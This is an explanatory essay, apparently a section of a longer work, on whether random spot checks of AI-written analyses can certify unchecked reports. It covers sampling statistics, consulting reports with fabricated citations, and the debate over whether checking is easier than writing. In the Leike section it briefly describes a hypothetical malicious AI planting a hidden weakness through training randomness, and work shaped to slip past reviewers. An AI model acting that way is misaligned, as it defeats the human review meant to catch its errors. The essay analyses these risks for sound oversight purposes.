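# Spot-checking AI-written analyses: whether a checked sample can certify the rest

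## What a spot check is and three things "certify" can mean

A spot check is a full comparison of one report, chosen from many, with the facts it describes. Organisations use spot checks when they must rely on more reports than they can verify, and they judge all the reports by the few they have checked. The practice is much older than AI. Manufacturers and their customers have long accepted or rejected whole shipments by testing a random sample, a method called acceptance sampling. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. It could not test every bullet because testing destroyed them, but shipping them all untested risked failures in battle.

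AI has brought the same problem to written analysis. A language model can write an evaluation or a market study in minutes, so an institution can end up with more of them than its staff can read. What we can conclude about the unchecked analyses from a checked sample depends on what "certify" means and on how the errors are spread across the analyses.

### Ten thousand evaluations

A hypothetical ministry pays for 10,000 local job-training programmes. Each year an AI system writes an evaluation of every programme from the provider's own enrolment lists, follow-up surveys and caseworkers' notes. Each evaluation states what share of the trainees were in work a year later. Officials use these figures to decide which programmes to renew, the finance ministry uses the national figure to set the budget, and job-seekers look up the course in their town. Reading all 10,000 evaluations at half an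 hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one official's work. It would not settle whether the figures are true, because that requires tracing the trainees in payroll records. The ministry has enough staff to do this for 300 programmes.

The ministry is invented, but its task is close to a real one. American states must report the share of participants in federally funded training who hold unsubsidised jobs in the fourth quarter after they leave. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Guidance on the use of Supplemental Wage Information* (2025) recommends matching participants' Social Security numbers against quarterly wage records as the most effective way to measure this share. The department's *Guidance for Validating Required Performance Data Submitted by Grant Recipients* (2025) encourages states and other recipients to compare random samples of participant files with source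 documents, though the department prescribes no sampling method. Both documents concern performance data in general, not AI-written evaluations.

The 10,000 evaluations are the batch, the fixed set that the ministry samples and wants to draw a conclusion about. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, requires auditors to make sure they are drawing from the right set, because they cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, a ministry that samples the evaluations on file learns nothing about programmes that were never evaluated.

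In a random sample, chance picks the reports and nobody's judgement does. In the simplest design each of the 10,000 evaluations has the same 3% chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the ministry first divides the batch into groups, such as regions, and then draws from each group at a known rate. Chance does more of the work here than one might expect. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, separate what the checked items establish by themselves from what the random draw adds. Let p be the share of the batch that reviewers have checked, μ the accuracy they found there, and ν the unknown accuracy of the rest. The accuracy of the whole batch is then

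θ = pμ + (1 − p)ν.

If all 300 evaluations prove correct, μ is 1. Since p is 0.03 and ν could be anything from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the batch could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The random draw makes the low end improbable, because 300 evaluations drawn at random from a bad batch would rarely all be correct.

Ground truth is the best available independent record of the facts, against which a reviewer checks a report. For the ministry, it is the payroll records. Even the best available record may be incomplete or open to dispute. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) calls ground truth "slippery" in the analysis of free text, where experts legitimately disagree.

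The error rate is the share of reports in the batch that are wrong by a stated standard. Suppose the ministry counts an evaluation as wrong if its figure is more than five percentage points from the payroll figure. Lowering that threshold to two points changes the error rate, even though the reports stay the same. Systematic distortion means errors that lean in one direction or follow a pattern, rather than scattered mistakes. The error rate alone can't reveal it, because it counts wrong reports without recording which way they are wrong.

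The reviewers' detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong report recognises that it is wrong. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement, so a larger sample does not fix poor detection. Some institutions replace the human reviewer with an AI judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. Choi and colleagues point out that human checks are still necessary to measure how often the judge errs.

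### What a spot check is not

Reading a report for plausibility is different from spot-checking it. A careful reader may catch a total that does not add up, but a false figure of 64% looks the same as a true one. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government in which the consulting firm cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The names would have reassured anyone who knew the field, and only someone who looked for the studies could discover that they did not exist. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, gathered five cases in which AI fabrications embarrassed governments.

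Before a model is used, it can be tested on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. The results are evidence of how it performs on those questions, but they may not carry over fully to the ministry's batch. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right on a text benchmark. On a second benchmark, which combines text with images, none of the eight models they ran, including GPT-5.5, got above 63.5%. A spot check avoids this gap because the checked reports come from the batch itself.

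Checking every item leaves no unchecked items to draw conclusions about. NIST describes acceptance sampling as a middle ground between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group validates the self-evaluation of every completed World Bank project, but only a sample of the self-evaluations from the two sister institutions that finance and insure private investment.

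### Where institutions already do this

British government departments sample AI-coded work on a large scale. Their main tool is Consult, which sorts the public's free-text replies to government consultations into themes. DSIT, the country's science and technology department, announced that after good early tests officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. By July 2026 the tool had a waiting list, according to the sign-up page *Consult* (2026), and the government planned a full rollout for 2027.

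Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions decided whether to trust Consult in a consultation on a reform of disability benefits. Reviewers, 125 in all, went through 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions. In the main phase, each reviewer saw an answer and the themes Consult had assigned to it, and corrected the themes where necessary. They left 73% of the answers unchanged. When two reviewers worked independently on the same answers, they ended with identical themes 65% of the time. Because this testing began before the consultation closed, later replies might have differed from the ones tested. The team therefore ran a "Dip Test" after closing, and reviewers checked another 200 answers per question, 3,400 in all. They again left 73% unchanged, and the team took this as support for using Consult on the full set.

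The Department for Transport instead has staff check the themes before its own tool sorts the responses. The tool proposes a list of themes, and staff read a random sample of responses to see whether the list is sound and complete. The tool then sorts every response under the approved themes, and a formal check of the sorting is optional. The department had put 200,000 responses through the tool by the time of the evaluation.

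The samples can also be very small. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of data extraction from clinical-trial documents, two experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen items that an AI model had adjudicated and agreed with all 24. They also confirmed 35 of the 40 items about which the model was least confident. From these results, the researchers estimated that the whole set was about as accurate as one annotated twice by hand. American lawyers who use AI to pick out the documents they must hand to the other side also validate the output with statistical samples. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, lists several court disputes over how they should do it.

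### Three senses of "certify"

When the ministry announces that spot checks have certified its evaluations, it could be making any of these claims:

- To certify the rate is to show, at a stated confidence, that no more than a given share of the batch is wrong. "At most 2% of the 10,000 evaluations are wrong" is a claim about the rate.
- To certify each report is to justify relying on any particular unchecked report, such as the evaluation of the welding course in one town.
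- To certify the conclusion is to justify the overall judgement drawn from the whole batch, for instance that 61% of trainees nationwide were in work a year later.

A spot check can certify a batch's error rate without certifying each report in it. Suppose the ministry has correctly shown that 2% of the evaluations are wrong, which is 200 evaluations. About six of them will turn up among the 300 checked, and the other 194 or so will stay in the files unmarked. An official about to close the welding course because of its unchecked figure knows that 98 in 100 such figures are right, but not whether this one is. The odds are worse than 98 in 100 if errors are especially common in evaluations of welding courses.

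The overall conclusion can also be wrong even when the error rate is low. Suppose 9,800 of the programmes have 50 trainees each and the other 200 have 1,000 each. Suppose also that the 200 wrong evaluations are those of the large programmes, and each overstates employment by 20 percentage points. The error rate is still 2%, but the evaluations count 40,000 of the 690,000 trainees as employed when they are not, which makes the national figure almost six points too high.

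A conclusion can also hold up when many of the individual labels do not, as happened with Consult. The reviewers changed the themes on 27% of the answers, which would defeat most claims of a low error rate. Yet when Incubator for AI ranked the themes by how often they occurred, once with Consult's labels and once with the reviewers', themes moved by half a place on average, and only 4 of the 140 moved more than two places. A department that wants to know which concerns were most common would get much the same answer from either set of labels.

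### How errors lie in the batch

A spot check can work very differently on two batches with the same error rate. In the simplest case, the errors are scattered. In one evaluation out of a hundred, the AI system misreads a table and prints 26% where the file has 62%, or the reverse, and these errors are unrelated to each other. The ministry can expect about three of them in its sample. Across the whole batch, the upward and downward errors largely cancel out, although each is serious for the programme concerned.

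A small error in the same direction in every report is harder to see. Suppose the system counts as employed anyone who told a caseworker that a job was about to start, even if the job fell through, and this adds three points to every figure. If no evaluation is more than five points off, the error rate by the ministry's standard is zero, and all 300 spot checks find no errors. But if the true national figure was 59% last year and the evaluations put it at 61% this year, the ministry will announce a rise of two points when employment among trainees has actually fallen by one, to 58%. Reviewers can catch this kind of error if they record the size and direction of every gap instead of just a pass or fail. The Consult reviewers' corrections also went mostly in one direction, adding 19,047 theme labels and removing only 6,498. Incubator for AI took this to mean that people were readier than the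 tool to include a theme. Since the labels are partly a matter of judgement, the count does not show whether the reviewers or the tool were wrong.

A single cause can also produce a cluster of errors. For example, if one region's software exports the number of trainees who finished the course in the column where the AI system expects the number in work, all 400 evaluations from that region will be wrong. About 12 of them should appear in a random sample of 300, and a reviewer who notices what they have in common can correct the other 388 without checking them one by one. If the faulty software belongs to a single provider with 20 programmes, the expected number in the sample is 0.6, and the ministry may well see none.

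Finally, errors may occur only where checking is hard. A case is hard to check if establishing whether a report is true takes much more work than average, or can't be done in time. Wage records produce many such cases. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, state wage records leave out self-employed people, federal employees, members of the military and farm workers, among others, and a state that collects no other evidence about them has to count them as not employed. Records for the fourth quarter after a trainee leaves also don't become available until late in the fifth.

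Suppose 500 of the ministry's programmes train people for self-employment, as taxi drivers or market gardeners, and the AI system relies on former trainees' own reports of whether they are working. One evaluation says 80% of them are in work, but the payroll records show 30%. Those records don't cover self-employed people, so the reviewer can't tell whether the other 50% are self-employed or out of work. Marking all such evaluations wrong would reject accurate ones too, so the reviewer would naturally set this one aside and draw another. If all the errors in the batch are in the evaluations of those 500 programmes, the 300 checks that the reviewers complete will find none of them.

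## The optimistic argument, and whether checking costs less than writing

An optimist can grant that errors sometimes sit where reviewers can't look, and still expect the ministry's 300 checks to do most of what it needs. Spelled out, the optimistic argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking a report costs less than writing one.
2. The reports in the sample represent the rest of the batch.
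3. Serious errors are common enough that some will turn up in the sample.
4. A reviewer who meets an error recognises it.
5. Writers who know that someone may check their reports take more care over them.

Therefore, a few checks keep the whole batch honest.

In the ministry's case, the "writer" is the AI system together with the company that built it and can change it. The premise about cost comes first because the ministry must be able to afford the checks. If checking an evaluation cost as much as writing one, the ministry might as well drop the AI system and have its own staff measure the employment rates.

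### Leike's case that evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, defended the first premise in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He hoped that AI could do most of the research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, while humans concentrated on evaluating that research, because he held that evaluation is generally easier than generation. His examples concern only how much effort it takes to judge one piece of work, and he did not argue that evaluating a few pieces is enough to certify the others.

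The formal example is NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, but checking a proposed combination takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that many NP problems have no quick solution method. If they are right, finding solutions to these problems is inherently harder than checking them.

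Leike's other examples are more familiar. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match without being able to play at that level, and the sport would not be much fun to watch if they couldn't. Buyers can compare two smartphones, including how they feel in the hand, though hardly any of them could build one. Companies spend much less time appraising an employee than the employee spends working. If appraisals carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped appraisals should outcompete those that do them carefully.

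Leike's figures come from academic research, which he concedes is notoriously hard to evaluate. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12 if four reviewers spend three hours each. When separate committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. Leike puts the agreement at 94% for papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. He finds this impressive, given that the authors did about 80 times as much work as the reviewers.

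### What agreement between committees shows

The 77% needs a baseline. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and picks them by lottery. Both accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so they agree

0.0625 + 0.5625 = 62.5%

of the time without reading a word. The real committees did better than that, so their reviews did contain some information. But if they accepted a quarter of the papers and disagreed on 23%, each of them turned down nearly half of the papers that the other accepted.

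Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness. Suppose that every paper has a right verdict. Whenever two committees disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the 23% of papers on which they disagreed add 11.5 points to their average accuracy. On the other 77%, they are either both right or both wrong. The agreement rate alone is therefore consistent with an average accuracy anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. The top of that range is more believable if the committees had independent evidence, but reviewers of the same paper mostly see the same text, as would two officials who read the same evaluation without opening the payroll records.

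Leike says only that the principle seems to hold for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance human knowledge. The committee's verdict is the ground truth for that task, but an accepted paper can still have many things wrong with it. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reported more than 100 AI-invented citations in papers that the conference had accepted. Two committees could have agreed to accept every one of those papers.

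### Where Leike's principle fails

Leike lists several exceptions himself. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but telling whether a block of scrambled data contains such a picture is very hard. Food supplements are an exception among consumer products because buyers lack the laboratory equipment to find out what is in a pill, and supplements often don't contain the stated amount of the active ingredient. The ministry's job-seekers are in much the same position, since they can read that a course gets 64% of its trainees into work but have no access to the payroll records.

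In his talk the following year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) mentioned another hard case, one close to the ministry's work. He said he did not know whether we have a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

The most troublesome exception is work designed to get past the reviewer. Leike imagines a malicious AI system that writes the code for training another model and plants a hidden weakness in that model purely by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss the flaw. Leike also asks how much easier evaluation remains when the reviewer can't try the product out. Nobody can safely run a program that might be dangerous, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He still considers it possible that adversarial work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Even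 without malice, training that rewards a model for passing review can favour errors that reviewers miss.

### The halting program

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected to using NP as evidence that checking is easier than writing. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we learn nothing from it about problems outside the class. He gave an example in which checking is harder. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running, is trivial, because a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

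Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday life and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's problem to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request with a twelve-inch pile. Confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one if they can't tell whether it does.

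Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for work that seems fine to the customer, who then has no urge to send it back. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers by that standard either. He argued that we need only a meaningful probability of catching fraud to delegate work to AI.

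Christiano also separated finding a flaw from confirming one. Finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, but verifying a correct claim that one exists is usually easy. He had looked at some entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked for examples where they couldn't. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common.

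Not all of Christiano's defence applies to the ministry. A customer who would accept any tall pile of sand can send work back. The ministry, however, wants evaluations of these particular 10,000 programmes, and rejecting the one for taxi drivers will not create wage records for self-employed people. The ministry could require every evaluation to list the trainees it counts as employed and the evidence for each, which would make some checks much quicker. A reported flaw may be easy to confirm, but somebody has to find it first, and the ministry's reviewers start with an evaluation in which no flaws are marked. A meaningful chance of catching fraud may be enough to discourage it, but an institution that wants to certify its reports needs to know how much fraud remains.

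### The household goods

In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this single question. He uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that accounts for many larger ones. He believed that Christiano regards verification as generally easy, a view Wentworth considered almost certainly wrong.

Wentworth drew his evidence from the things in his house. If he picked one at random, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice, manufacturers have little reason to do better. In the discussion below the essay, he described sitting at a desk with the screen badly placed. He would bend his neck to see it without thinking, and later have to work out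 why his neck hurt. He expects delegation to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people who don't know what to look for will accept work without noticing its faults.

The discussion also contains a case that counts against Leike's example of employers. A product works only if each of 100 workers has done their part correctly. The product fails, and one worker wonders whether their component was to blame. Finding out which part failed would be a large and expensive project, so even in hindsight nobody may know who did the job well. Appraising that worker would cost little, but the appraisal would not be based on whether the component worked.

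Christiano did not reply to this essay, and several commenters thought it misdescribed his view. One accused Wentworth of attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's principle is that verification is easier than generation, but the essay argues against the claim that verification is easy. A refrigerator may well have faults that its owner can't see, but this counts against the principle only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults.

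### Cheaper than writing, and cheap

The commenter's logic was right, but it makes the principle less useful to anyone who relies on spot checks. Someone deciding whether to do a job or hand it over should compare the time needed to check the work with the time needed to do it. An institution that already holds a large batch of reports has to fit the checks into a fixed budget. Twelve hours of review is about 1% of the time it takes to write a NeurIPS paper, by Leike's figures, but reviewing 10,000 such papers would still take 120,000 hours, or about 70 years of one person's work.

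The comparison also depends on what we count as writing. Someone who solves an NP problem can hand over the solution, and the checker needs nothing else to verify it. But to check that 64% of trainees were in work, the ministry's reviewer has to trace them in the payroll records, as a careful evaluator would have done to get the figure. Checking this kind of report takes about as much work as measuring the outcome properly, and much more than writing down a number.

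When people wrote the reports, the time needed to write one and the time needed to check it were not vastly different. AI has cut the writing time, but for many reports it has cut the checking time much less. Suppose that a human evaluator needed 50 hours to evaluate each programme and that a full check takes 10 hours. With 25,000 hours of evaluators' time a year, the ministry could have commissioned 500 evaluations. An AI system that needs five minutes of staff and computing time per evaluation can cover all 10,000 programmes in 833 hours.

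| | Written by evaluators | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write one evaluation | 50 hours | 5 minutes |
| Time to check one evaluation | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking time ÷ writing time | 0.2 | 120 |
| Evaluations in the batch | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share covered by 300 checks | 60% | 3% |

A check takes 10 hours in both columns, but the first premise of the optimistic argument is true only in the left-hand one. The drop in the share checked from 60% to 3% need not ruin the sample, because what a random sample can prove depends much more on the number of checks than on the share of the batch they cover. But a job-seeker who looks up a course is now very unlikely to be reading a figure that anyone has verified. The ministry has also lost some checking that evaluators did as they worked, which it never had to pay for separately. An evaluator who spent 50 hours on a programme would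 have caught some mistakes, such as a class of 30 recorded as having 45 people in work.

AI can also reduce the work of checking. In his talk, Leike suggested having one model look for bugs in a program that another has written, so that the human only has to confirm them. The model that looks for bugs takes the role of the person who, in Christiano's argument, reports the flaw. In an experiment that Leike cites, people who read an AI model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working without them. For the ministry, software that matched enrolment lists to payroll records might reduce a check from 10 hours to a few minutes in the easy cases, but the self-employed would still be missing from the records. Leike said the main difficulty with AI assistants is knowing when to trust them on tasks that people can't evaluate directly.

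So the first premise holds for some kinds of work and fails for others, and it is more likely to fail for AI-written reports about facts in the world. The optimist would do better to assume only that an institution has the resources to check a few hundred reports. The ministry has them by assumption. But an institution that can check its reports may still not do so.

### Cheap checks that nobody made

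In less than a year, all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms had to correct, withdraw or defend reports with false or garbled citations, even though looking up a footnote is about as easy as a check can be.

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee for a report to the government's employment department that contained invented references, according to AB magazine, which the accountancy body ACCA publishes. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had alerted the press to the references. A month later The Independent, a local news outlet, found nonexistent studies in the Canadian healthcare report described earlier, which cost $1.6 million. Deloitte acknowledged the errors in both reports and submitted amended versions. In May 2026 EY's Canadian firm withdrew a 2025 study in which an AI model had made up as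 many as 60% of the references, according to AB magazine. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, brought those errors to light.

GPTZero also found the errors in KPMG's October 2025 report on how businesses use AI agents. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, according to its June 2026 article *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, reprinted by Swissinfo. The Swiss bank UBS called KPMG's account of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG then took the report off some of its websites, about eight months after publishing it. Several trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had already cited its findings.

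PwC followed in July 2026. The Next Web's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026) describes four reports from the firm's Middle East business that GPTZero flagged and the Financial Times again verified. PwC cited its own survey for the claim that 70% of chief executives in the region expect generative AI to reshape their business, but the footnote led to a news article that never mentioned the survey. The web address in another footnote still had a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. The report that GPTZero considered the worst promoted a framework called "Citizen Pulse" and named several national governments as users. GPTZero found little public evidence that the framework exists anywhere else. The Decoder reported that PwC told the Financial Times it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

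We can't tell from these cases how common the problem is. GPTZero picked out suspicious reports with an automated search, so the reports it exposed are far from a random sample. It also sells the kind of tool it used to find the errors, but the Financial Times's verification and the denials from the organisations concerned leave little doubt that the errors at KPMG were real.

The KPMG report also shows that checking takes more work the more the reviewer wants to know. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 of the report's citations. Five accurately identified a real source, 28 had a wrong title or other false detail but could be matched to a real source, and 12 were too vague to match with confidence, even after what GPTZero calls "extensive detective work". The investigators then compared the 33 identified sources with KPMG's claims. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported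 it in part, and 14 did not support it at all. One of the 14 was a railway company's 2019 press release, which KPMG had cited as evidence of AI agents at work, years before such agents were on sale. To find out whether a claim was true, regardless of its citation, someone had to ask the organisation concerned, as the journalists did with UBS.

Even the quickest of these checks takes time, and the person who does it is rarely rewarded. GPTZero says consultants, lawyers and officials readily let AI handle citations because creating and checking them is laborious. The time also adds up over a large batch. If each of the ministry's 10,000 evaluations had 20 footnotes and each footnote took two minutes to look up, checking them all would take 6,667 hours, or about four years of one official's work.

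KPMG could have found the problem by checking a few footnotes, however. Only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate, so the chance that two picked at random would both be accurate was 5/45 × 4/44, or about 1%. A colleague would almost certainly have found a bad one within ten minutes. KPMG's spokesman said its guidelines already required staff to validate AI content and verify sources. Either staff skipped these checks before the report came out or nobody acted on the results.

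## What a clean random sample proves

Suppose the ministry draws 300 evaluations at random, traces the trainees in the payroll records, and finds that every figure is within five points of the right one. Suppose also, optimistically, that the reviewers can check all 300 and miss nothing. The ministry can then use simple arithmetic to put an upper limit on the error rate.

### The rule of three

If a share p of the evaluations is wrong, a random draw picks a correct one with probability 1 − p. The chance that n draws all pick correct ones is very close to

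(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 draws, this gives:

| Share wrong | Wrong evaluations in the batch | Chance that all 300 checks come back clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | less than 1 in a million |
| 2% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |

Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

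p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 checks, that is 1%. The ministry can state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of its evaluations are wrong, which certifies the rate in the sense defined earlier. About 100 evaluations could still be wrong.

Doctors call this formula the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon whose first 60 patients had no case of a certain complication can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

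The 95% means that a batch with more than 1% wrong would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the ministry had reason to believe beforehand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change such beliefs. The paper is about safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model, but the method applies here too. A clean sample of 300 is about 4.5 times as likely if 0.5% of the evaluations are wrong as if 1% are. An official who had thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 4.5 to 1.

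Kaur uses this kind of calculation to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. If a harm would occur in 1% of trials, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the risk of falsely certifying safety below 5%. Much rarer harms would require too many trials to be practical.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

Checking 3% of the evaluations can be enough to judge the other 97%, though many people feel it is too few. A randomly drawn evaluation is wrong with probability p whether the batch holds ten thousand or a million. Batch size matters only because the ministry doesn't put an evaluation back after drawing it. Each correct one it removes slightly raises the proportion of wrong ones among the rest, which makes a clean sample a little less likely to occur by luck. This effect is noticeable only if the sample is a sizeable part of the batch.

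| Reports in the batch | Most wrong reports that 300 clean checks leave possible | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 97 | 0.97% |
| 100,000 | about 990 | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | about 9,900 | 0.99% |

The same holds for an estimated average. Choi and colleagues multiply the variance of their estimate by 1 − n/N, where n is the size of the sample and N is the size of the batch. For the ministry this factor is 0.97, which narrows the margin of error by about 1.5%. GAO's *FAM Volume 1* (2025), the manual that US government auditors use for federal accounts, gives sample sizes for any batch of more than 5,000 items. According to the manual, the adjustment for smaller batches is generally small unless the sample exceeds a tenth of the batch.

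The same possible share of errors means more possible errors in a larger batch. American lawyers face this problem when they use AI to sort documents and then check a sample of the discarded ones for relevant documents it missed, which is called an elusion test. If they discard a million documents and find nothing relevant in a sample of 300, the pile could still hold about 9,900 relevant documents. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool*, a 2023 case cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, the results of searching the discarded documents for one more term cast doubt on the reliability of such a test.

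### When one or two checks fail

A sample that contains errors still supports an upper bound on the error rate, but a weaker one. The bound is the error rate at which a sample would contain that many errors or fewer 5% of the time. If one of the 300 evaluations is wrong, the bound rises from about 1% to 1.6%, or some 155 evaluations. If two are wrong, it rises to 2.1%, or some 205. Finding a single error can even be mildly good news, because the ministry should expect three if the error rate is 1%. Finding exactly one is more than twice as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

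Auditors choose a sample size in advance, based on how many failures they expect. Under GAO's tables, an auditor can accept an internal control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each invoice, if the sample shows with 90% confidence that staff fail to follow it no more than 5% of the time. An auditor who expects no failures checks 45 items and accepts the control only if all are in order. A sample of 78 items allows one failure, and a sample of 105 allows two.

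The ministry has to choose between such plans before it sees any results. To certify a 1% limit at 95% confidence while allowing for one error, it needs 473 checks. Suppose it starts with 300, finds one error, and only then decides to check another 173, hoping they are clean. If the true rate is 1%, it now has two chances to issue a certificate wrongly, which raises the risk of doing so from 5% to about 7.5%. GAO therefore tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and read the result off the same tables.

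### Errors that come in groups

The bound holds even when errors are clustered, as they often are in AI-written reports, where one faulty instruction can spoil hundreds of reports at once. People often think otherwise because the formula (1 − p)ⁿ multiplies probabilities, which seems to require independent errors. But in a simple random sample from a fixed batch, the randomness comes entirely from the draw. The number of ways to pick 300 evaluations that avoid the wrong ones depends on how many are wrong, not on where they are in the batch. If 400 evaluations are wrong, the chance of a clean sample is about 4 in a million, whether they all come from one region or are scattered across the country.

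Many economists make a related mistake, according to Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They believe they must widen their margins of error whenever people in the same group, such as a state, resemble each other. If the researcher has drawn people at random from the whole population and wants only to estimate the population's average, no adjustment is needed, and making one can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

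Clustering does matter if the ministry draws whole groups. Suppose 500 providers run 20 programmes each, and the ministry saves effort by picking 15 providers at random and checking all their programmes, which also comes to 300 checks. Suppose too that 25 providers have software that makes all their evaluations wrong, so 5% of the batch is wrong. The ministry has about a 46% chance of picking none of those 25, whereas 300 evaluations drawn individually at random would almost certainly include some of theirs. Finding no errors at 15 providers supports only the claim that at most about 18% of providers are faulty.

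Usually the reports in a group are similar without being all right or all wrong together. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with what he called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1).

Here n̄ is the average number of reports checked per group, and ρ measures how alike reports in the same group are, where 0 means no more alike than reports from different groups and 1 means identical. With 20 reports per provider and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The ministry's 300 checks then give about as much information as 103 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of roughly 3% instead of 1%.

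The loss can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. He found that the standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's average and the true one, was three times as large when he allowed for the shared passages as when he treated the questions as independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions were worth only about a ninth as many independent ones, or about 1,000.

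### A new model makes a new batch

Miller makes this allowance because he wants to know how a model would do on questions outside the test. The ministry has the same problem if it uses this year's checks to vouch for next year's evaluations, which had no chance of selection. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar ones. NIST notes that the second is more uncertain, and that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe.

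The ministry's forecast is even less reliable. All of this year's evaluations came from the same model and prompt, and caseworkers filled in the same forms. If next year's forms are different, the ministry has a sample of only one year from which to predict their effect, no matter how many evaluations it checked.

A new model version or a reworded prompt therefore makes a new batch, which needs its own sample. If the AI company updates its model in June and the ministry's 300 checks all came from evaluations written before then, the later ones are untested, even if they are in the same annual folder. GAO requires auditors to define the period a test covers. They must also decide whether several locations form one batch or need separate samples, which depends on how uniformly the locations work and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion about each. The ministry's national sample will include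 about 12 evaluations from a region that has 400. If all 12 are right, as many as 22% of that region's evaluations could still be wrong.

### Auditing the provider

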